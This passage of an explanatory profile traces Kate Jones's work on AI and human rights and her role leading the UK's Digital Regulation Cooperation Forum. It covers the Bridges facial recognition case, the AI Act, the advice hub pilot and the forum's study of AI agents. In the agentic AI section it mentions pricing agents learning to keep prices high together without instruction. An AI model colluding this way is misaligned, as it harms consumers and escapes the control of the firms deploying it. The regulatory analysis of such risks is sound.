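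The police in Bridges's case had also made procedural mistakes. They had written a data protection impact assessment on the basis that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life, so the judges found it deficient. They had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which breached their duty under British equality law. The judges noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased. They also held that a supplier's commercial confidentiality does not reduce a public body's duty to check. Jones concluded that anyone buying an AI system needs to understand how it works, or to have adequate assurance about it.

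The court's remedy was a declaration on the points Bridges had won. It did not ban facial recognition, and South Wales Police later brought it back for some purposes. This fits Jones's view in her Carnegie Council article that the police may be allowed to use facial recognition if the law limits it carefully and they collect as little data as possible. Liberty said on its website that the technology breached everyone's human rights and called for a ban. The case also shows how hard it can be to obtain a remedy, since the judges thought many of the people scanned had probably not known they were being scanned.

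### What should companies and governments do?

Most of Jones's recommendations would take effect before anyone went to court. She wanted companies to recruit human rights experts to their AI ethics teams, look for risks to human rights throughout a product's life, and make decisions explainable. She also wanted people to be able to complain to the company about decisions that involved AI.

She wrote that governments should train the officials who buy AI systems and use contracts to make suppliers meet human rights standards. They should also fund regulators such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission adequately, and set standards for impact assessments and audits. These checks were still unreliable. The DRCF, which Jones would join a few months later, had reported in 2022 that auditors of algorithms lacked agreed rules and often lacked access to the systems. But audits could find serious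 problems. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by the Dutch government that year, and six failed to meet its requirements.

Jones was less consistent about legislation. In her chapter on processes, she wrote that governments urgently needed effective regulation and could not wait to see how AI developed. But in her recommendations, she asked them only to "consider" regulation that covers all sectors. The British government had announced in July 2022 that it preferred an approach without new legislation.

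She asked the UN to adopt principles on AI and human rights in a document that software developers could understand, as a companion to the Guiding Principles. She also proposed a permanent forum for technology companies, human rights experts and technical standards bodies. She wanted UN bodies to check the risks to human rights before using AI themselves.

### Which risks did she cover?

Jones concentrated on privacy, discrimination, manipulation, unfair decisions and the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. She also mentioned mass unemployment and military weapons. Her section on manipulation applied the question of freedom of thought from her 2019 paper to AI that detects or imitates emotions. She pointed out that data protection law may not cover such a system if it doesn't identify anyone. For example, a billboard can change its advertising according to the reactions of people walking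 past without identifying them.

She did not discuss whether people might lose control of advanced AI or whether AI might cause a catastrophe. She came closest when she wrote that AI's capacity to improve itself may make its consequences hard to predict. To address this, she recommended consulting widely and continuing to review systems after their release. She also wrote that self-improvement does not prevent people from constraining AI with rules, but she did not examine whether this would hold for much more capable systems.

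Her framework could be extended to these risks, because states have a duty to protect life. But legal remedies would be of little use after a disaster that had killed the claimants. Some human rights campaigners have been hostile to the subject. Effective altruism is a movement whose members often work on existential risks from AI. In its statement *UN Global Digital Compact*, the digital rights organisation Access Now called the influence of people aligned with the movement a threat to governance based on human rights, an argument Jones did not make.

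### The AI Act and the European convention

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Jones wrote her paper, and she regarded it as one of the main exceptions to the neglect of human rights. It entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, including one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

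Jones also expected the Council of Europe's planned convention to clarify how human rights apply to AI. Governments began signing it in September 2024, and the UK was among the first. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. In mid-June 2026, the entry for *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database still gave no date for its entry into force for the EU. The convention requires governments to address the risks from private companies' use of AI, but each government can either apply the convention's own rules to companies or take other measures.

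## What has she done as head of the UK regulators' forum?

One online product can come under four regulators at once. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI shopping assistant. The assistant handles personal data, so the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has an interest in it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, might act if the assistant misled customers or if a dominant company used it to shut out rivals. If the assistant arranges credit or insurance, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates that part of the service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the online safety rules, which could apply if the assistant searches the web or lets users share content.

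Regulators with different duties can also want different things from the same company. In May 2021, according to Rijo, the CMA and the ICO issued a joint statement that cited Google's Privacy Sandbox as an ongoing case. Google planned to stop other companies from using cookies to track people across the web in its Chrome browser. This would have helped privacy, but it might also have made advertisers more dependent on Google, which had plenty of its own data. The two regulators described their aims as complementary, but they had to work together to achieve both in a case like this.

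The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the DRCF in July 2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021. The ICO became the Information Commission in September 2026 and kept the same functions.

### A forum that cannot give orders

The DRCF has no legal powers. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), it is a voluntary forum, not a statutory body or a company. The heads of the four regulators must agree unanimously on its strategy, workplan and budget. The regulators normally split the costs equally, and any of them can leave by giving notice. Even a unanimous decision cannot compel a member to do anything, because each regulator remains accountable for its own work.

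The chief executive proposes the budget, develops the programme of work and leads the staff, but she answers to the heads of the regulators, who set the strategy. *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (Howes and Gill, 2026), an explainer for the Institute for Government think tank, puts the team at around 20 full-time staff, and Rijo reports the same figure. The staff are seconded from the regulators or employed through Ofcom. The forum's output is good evidence of what Jones has managed, but weaker evidence of what she would have chosen to do, because she doesn't set the strategy.

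In December 2021 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the DRCF "a small step in the right direction" but complained that it could not direct its members. The committee proposed renaming it the Digital Regulation Board and giving it a basis in law, an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between regulators. The government refused in March 2022. According to Rijo, it feared that giving a board power over the regulators would undermine their independence and make it less clear who was accountable.

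Both sides had a reasonable case. A body that needs unanimity cannot settle a serious disagreement, and a company caught between two regulators has nobody to appeal to. But Parliament gave each regulator its own duties. If a board overruled the ICO on privacy, it would be unclear who should defend the decision to Parliament or in court. The government's refusal meant the forum still had to rely on persuasion when Jones took it over a year later.

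### Appointment and first months

The DRCF announced her appointment on 4 April 2023 and she started on 2 May. She replaced Gill Whitehead, who had become Ofcom's group director for online safety (DRCF, 2023). In the DRCF's *Kate Jones appointed CEO* (2023), Jones called the regulation of emerging technologies "one of the most important challenges of our time" and promised to promote "a coherent and collaborative regulatory landscape". John Edwards, the Information Commissioner and the forum's chair, called the role "vital in ensuring a joined-up approach to digital regulation". The announcement described Jones as an international and human rights lawyer, but neither she nor Edwards mentioned human rights in their quoted remarks.

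The regulators have kept Jones on beyond the two-year first term of a DRCF chief executive. The forum still described her as its chief executive in August 2026, as did Rijo that November.

She inherited a programme that covered children's safety and privacy, online advertising, the auditing of algorithms and help for innovative companies. The DRCF's *Kate Jones speaks at Westminster eForum Policy Conference* (2023), a summary of a speech she gave that July, also lists regulators' skills and the technology they use for supervision as priorities.

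In June 2023 the forum launched the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation, which brings together bodies doing similar work in other countries. Jones had been in the job for only a few weeks, so much of the planning was probably done before she arrived. *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, by Schlesinger and Kretschmer, lists related models in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Ireland. The two academics, who conducted in-depth interviews and had unusual access to the forum, consider it a notable innovation and think other countries may inevitably follow. The spread of the model is good evidence that regulators elsewhere have the same problem, but it isn't evidence of how well the British forum solves it.

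### The AI and Digital Hub

The forum's largest experiment under Jones was a free advice service for companies, the AI and Digital Hub. The DRCF's *Press Releases* page dates its launch to 22 April 2024. Without the hub, a start-up whose product raised questions about both data protection and financial regulation would have to approach each regulator separately and reconcile the answers itself.

To qualify, a company needed an innovative product that used AI or digital technology, offered a benefit to the public or the economy, and raised questions for at least two of the four regulators. The company described the product on an application form and explained which rules it was unsure about. Policy and legal specialists from the regulators then worked with the company to refine its question. One regulator led the drafting, and every regulator involved had to approve the reply. The advice was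 informal and did not bind the regulators. They also published anonymised case studies so that other companies could use the answers.

The results were modest. According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the Hub received 30 applications during its year of operation. Nine companies got full responses and 11 got partial help. The others did not meet the criteria or dropped out. Most applicants were small or micro businesses, and most of their questions were about AI. A marketing campaign produced 3.1 million impressions on LinkedIn, so limited publicity was not the only reason for the low number of applications. Some companies also did not know enough about the rules to ask a useful question.

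The Hub was also slow. The regulators aimed to answer within 56 days, but accepted applications took between 93 and 169. A start-up could easily have changed its product in that time. Some of the delay came from arranging meetings with the companies and from guidance that the regulators were still writing. But the four regulators also had different procedures for approving advice, disagreed about how much risk to take, and struggled to agree on wording. These problems are to be expected in a forum where no member can overrule another. A statutory board might have resolved disagreements faster, although its lawyers would still have had to check the advice.

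The pilot cost £1.27 million, including about £256,000 for setup. That is roughly £63,000 for each of the 20 companies that received a response. The figure overstates the cost of the advice alone, because the money also paid for the website, evaluation, marketing and case studies. A second year would presumably have been cheaper per company.

The DRCF commissioned an evaluation from the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, a consultancy. Companies reported that they understood the rules better, had saved time and money, and felt more confident. One said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing which requirements existed. Another made the UK a priority market after getting the DRCF's advice. The regulators said they had learned to work together more easily.

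This is encouraging, but it rests largely on what a few participants said about a free service. The evaluation found that some companies had hoped for quicker answers. The DRCF's own paper concluded that the Hub had given "timely" advice, which is hard to reconcile with its figures. The evaluators recommended continuing the Hub with a modest expansion. They thought the best value would come from combining an improved Hub with other services, such as short, intensive projects on a particular regulatory problem.

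### Growth, fairness and human rights

About a month after the pilot ended, Jones spoke at an event where techUK, the technology industry's trade association, launched a report on pro-growth regulation. Jones (2025), in *techUK pro-growth regulation report launch*, called effective regulation "an important piece of the growth jigsaw", arguing that clear rules make businesses more willing to invest and consumers more willing to try new technology. She cited growth commitments from all four regulators and said that the Hub had saved companies time. She also said that all the members wanted a next phase but were still considering how to fund it.

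Others at the DRCF shared Jones's emphasis on growth. The forum had adopted a three-year vision in its 2024/25 workplan, which Jones summarised in the speech as protecting people online while supporting innovation and growth. In the 2025/26 workplan, Sarah Cardell, who headed the CMA and by then chaired the forum, made the UK's attractiveness to innovators the theme of her term.

Jones did not mention human rights in the speech. She asked for a "clear and proportionate regulatory environment", by which she meant rules that give businesses enough confidence to invest and innovate. The proportionality test in her Chatham House papers instead concerns limits on rights.

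Other DRCF texts come closer to her earlier subject. According to the FCA, an April 2024 DRCF blog on fairness in AI said the regulators wanted to make sure that AI did not expose anyone to discrimination or unfair treatment. The forum's work on AI agents refers to people's "information rights" and to consumer rights, and members have statutory powers over both. None of the four members is generally responsible for enforcing the ECHR or the ICCPR, although the Human Rights Act requires them to respect Convention rights in their own decisions.

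In 2023, Jones wanted governments to fund the Equality and Human Rights Commission adequately. The commission has the broadest responsibility for human rights of any public body in Britain, but it is not a member of the DRCF. Membership is open to independent public bodies whose statutory powers to regulate digital services overlap significantly with the existing members' work. The commission enforces equality law across the economy, so it might not qualify. However, the terms of reference allow the regulators to bring in other organisations as partners on particular projects, and the commission would be an obvious partner for a project on discrimination by algorithms.

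Jones speaks for four regulators who have to agree on the forum's policy, and at techUK she was addressing an industry audience about growth, so the speeches don't show that she has changed her mind about human rights. She has kept a connection with her old field as a trustee of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, a role the IAPP lists alongside her DRCF post.

### From answering questions to studying AI agents

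In July 2025 the DRCF (2025) announced that it would work with the government's Regulatory Innovation Office on a digital library, where companies could find digital policy and regulation in one place. Jones said the forum wanted to make the rules "simpler to find, understand and navigate". A library can serve any number of companies without anyone having to approve each answer separately, but it cannot cover how the rules apply to each company's own product.

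The DRCF launched the Hub's successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, on 10 October 2025. It offers events and advice on a topic that the regulators choose, whereas the pilot started from each company's question. The DRCF chose agentic AI as the first topic, meaning systems that can make decisions and take actions without a person prompting each one. Jones said that the regulators had learned from the pilot and wanted to get to "the core of innovator needs".

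The DRCF asked for written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. Because it is not a legal entity, its *Call for Views* warned that anything people sent would count as information submitted to each of the four regulators. A company might reasonably hesitate to describe a problem with its product on those terms.

In March 2026 the forum published the foresight paper that describes the retail assistant. All four regulators agreed that existing law applies to AI agents and that a company remains responsible for complying when an agent acts with some autonomy, though the paper is not a statement of policy. Several of the risks they discussed arise because agents act faster than people can follow. An agent might compare products, accept the terms and pay almost simultaneously, so that the customer never sees what she has agreed to. Agents that set prices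 might learn to keep them high together, even if no company had told them to. If an agent refused someone a refund, that person might find it hard to discover why or to contest the decision.

Jones gave her own views in April, in a DRCF (2026) article on what companies had told the forum. She wrote that agents work "at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed", and that it becomes less clear who is liable when they make decisions autonomously. She also expected agents to make employees more productive and help small firms do more with fewer resources.

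The companies made more specific suggestions. They wanted an agent's permission to expire when its task is finished, so that an agent asked to find a mortgage would stop once the customer had one. They also wanted the rules to depend on a system's autonomy and use, so that an agent handling someone's savings would face stricter duties than one organising a calendar. Finally, they asked for clearer guidance on data protection, which small businesses found time-consuming. These ideas are sensible, but they came from the firms that would be regulated, and consumers may have different priorities.

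The DRCF (2026) gave consumers more attention in its next workplan, published on 27 April 2026. The plan included research into what consumers think about the risks of AI, a review of the measures for managing those risks, and a Research Lab to coordinate the four regulators' research. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) also lists smart data, economic growth and online harms among the priorities. Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026) reports that on 30 June the forum asked for public views on which risks people would tolerate in exchange for the benefits of AI, and which tools could keep the risks to a tolerable level without unduly restricting AI.

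That question differs from the one Jones asked in her Chatham House papers. If most consumers would accept some loss of privacy for a cheaper service, a survey will record the risk as tolerable. Under human rights law, the minority who object still have a right to privacy, and someone has to justify interfering with it. A survey cannot determine what people are entitled to, but it can reveal harms that regulators have overlooked, so the two approaches can work together.

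Jones also took the subject to Parliament that June, at a breakfast the forum hosted with the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. According to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026), she opened the event by stressing the importance of a sector-by-sector approach to AI, with the DRCF keeping the different areas of regulation coherent. In 2023 she had recommended that governments consider regulation covering all sectors. The two positions are compatible, because a general law could leave enforcement to each sector's regulator. But a sector-by-sector approach also best fits the remits of the four regulators she represents.

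The work on agents soon became more urgent. The March paper had described most agents then in use as needing close supervision and handling tasks of only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. By the autumn the regulators were preparing for personal agents that act for ordinary consumers. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the DRCF's joint statement of 30 October, set out how existing law applies to these products and how the regulators would work together as more people used them.

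On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers about the same products. In the letter, which the DRCF (2026) published, the regulators also said they wanted companies to talk to them "early and openly" about new agents, and complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". The tone was sharper than that of the innovation hubs, which had mostly asked what regulators could do for companies. The forum cannot make a company cooperate, but its members can use their own powers to investigate and fine.

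In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) welcomed the letter and wanted the government to be equally firm. He pointed out that the regulators focused mainly on protecting consumers, while people would also use agents to deal with public services. To his knowledge, nobody senior in government had published a position on how that should work. He argued that the rules for public services should not simply follow those for shopping, because a mistaken benefits claim is usually harder to put right than a mistaken purchase. The DRCF's members do not run public services, so it can do little about the lack of a government position.
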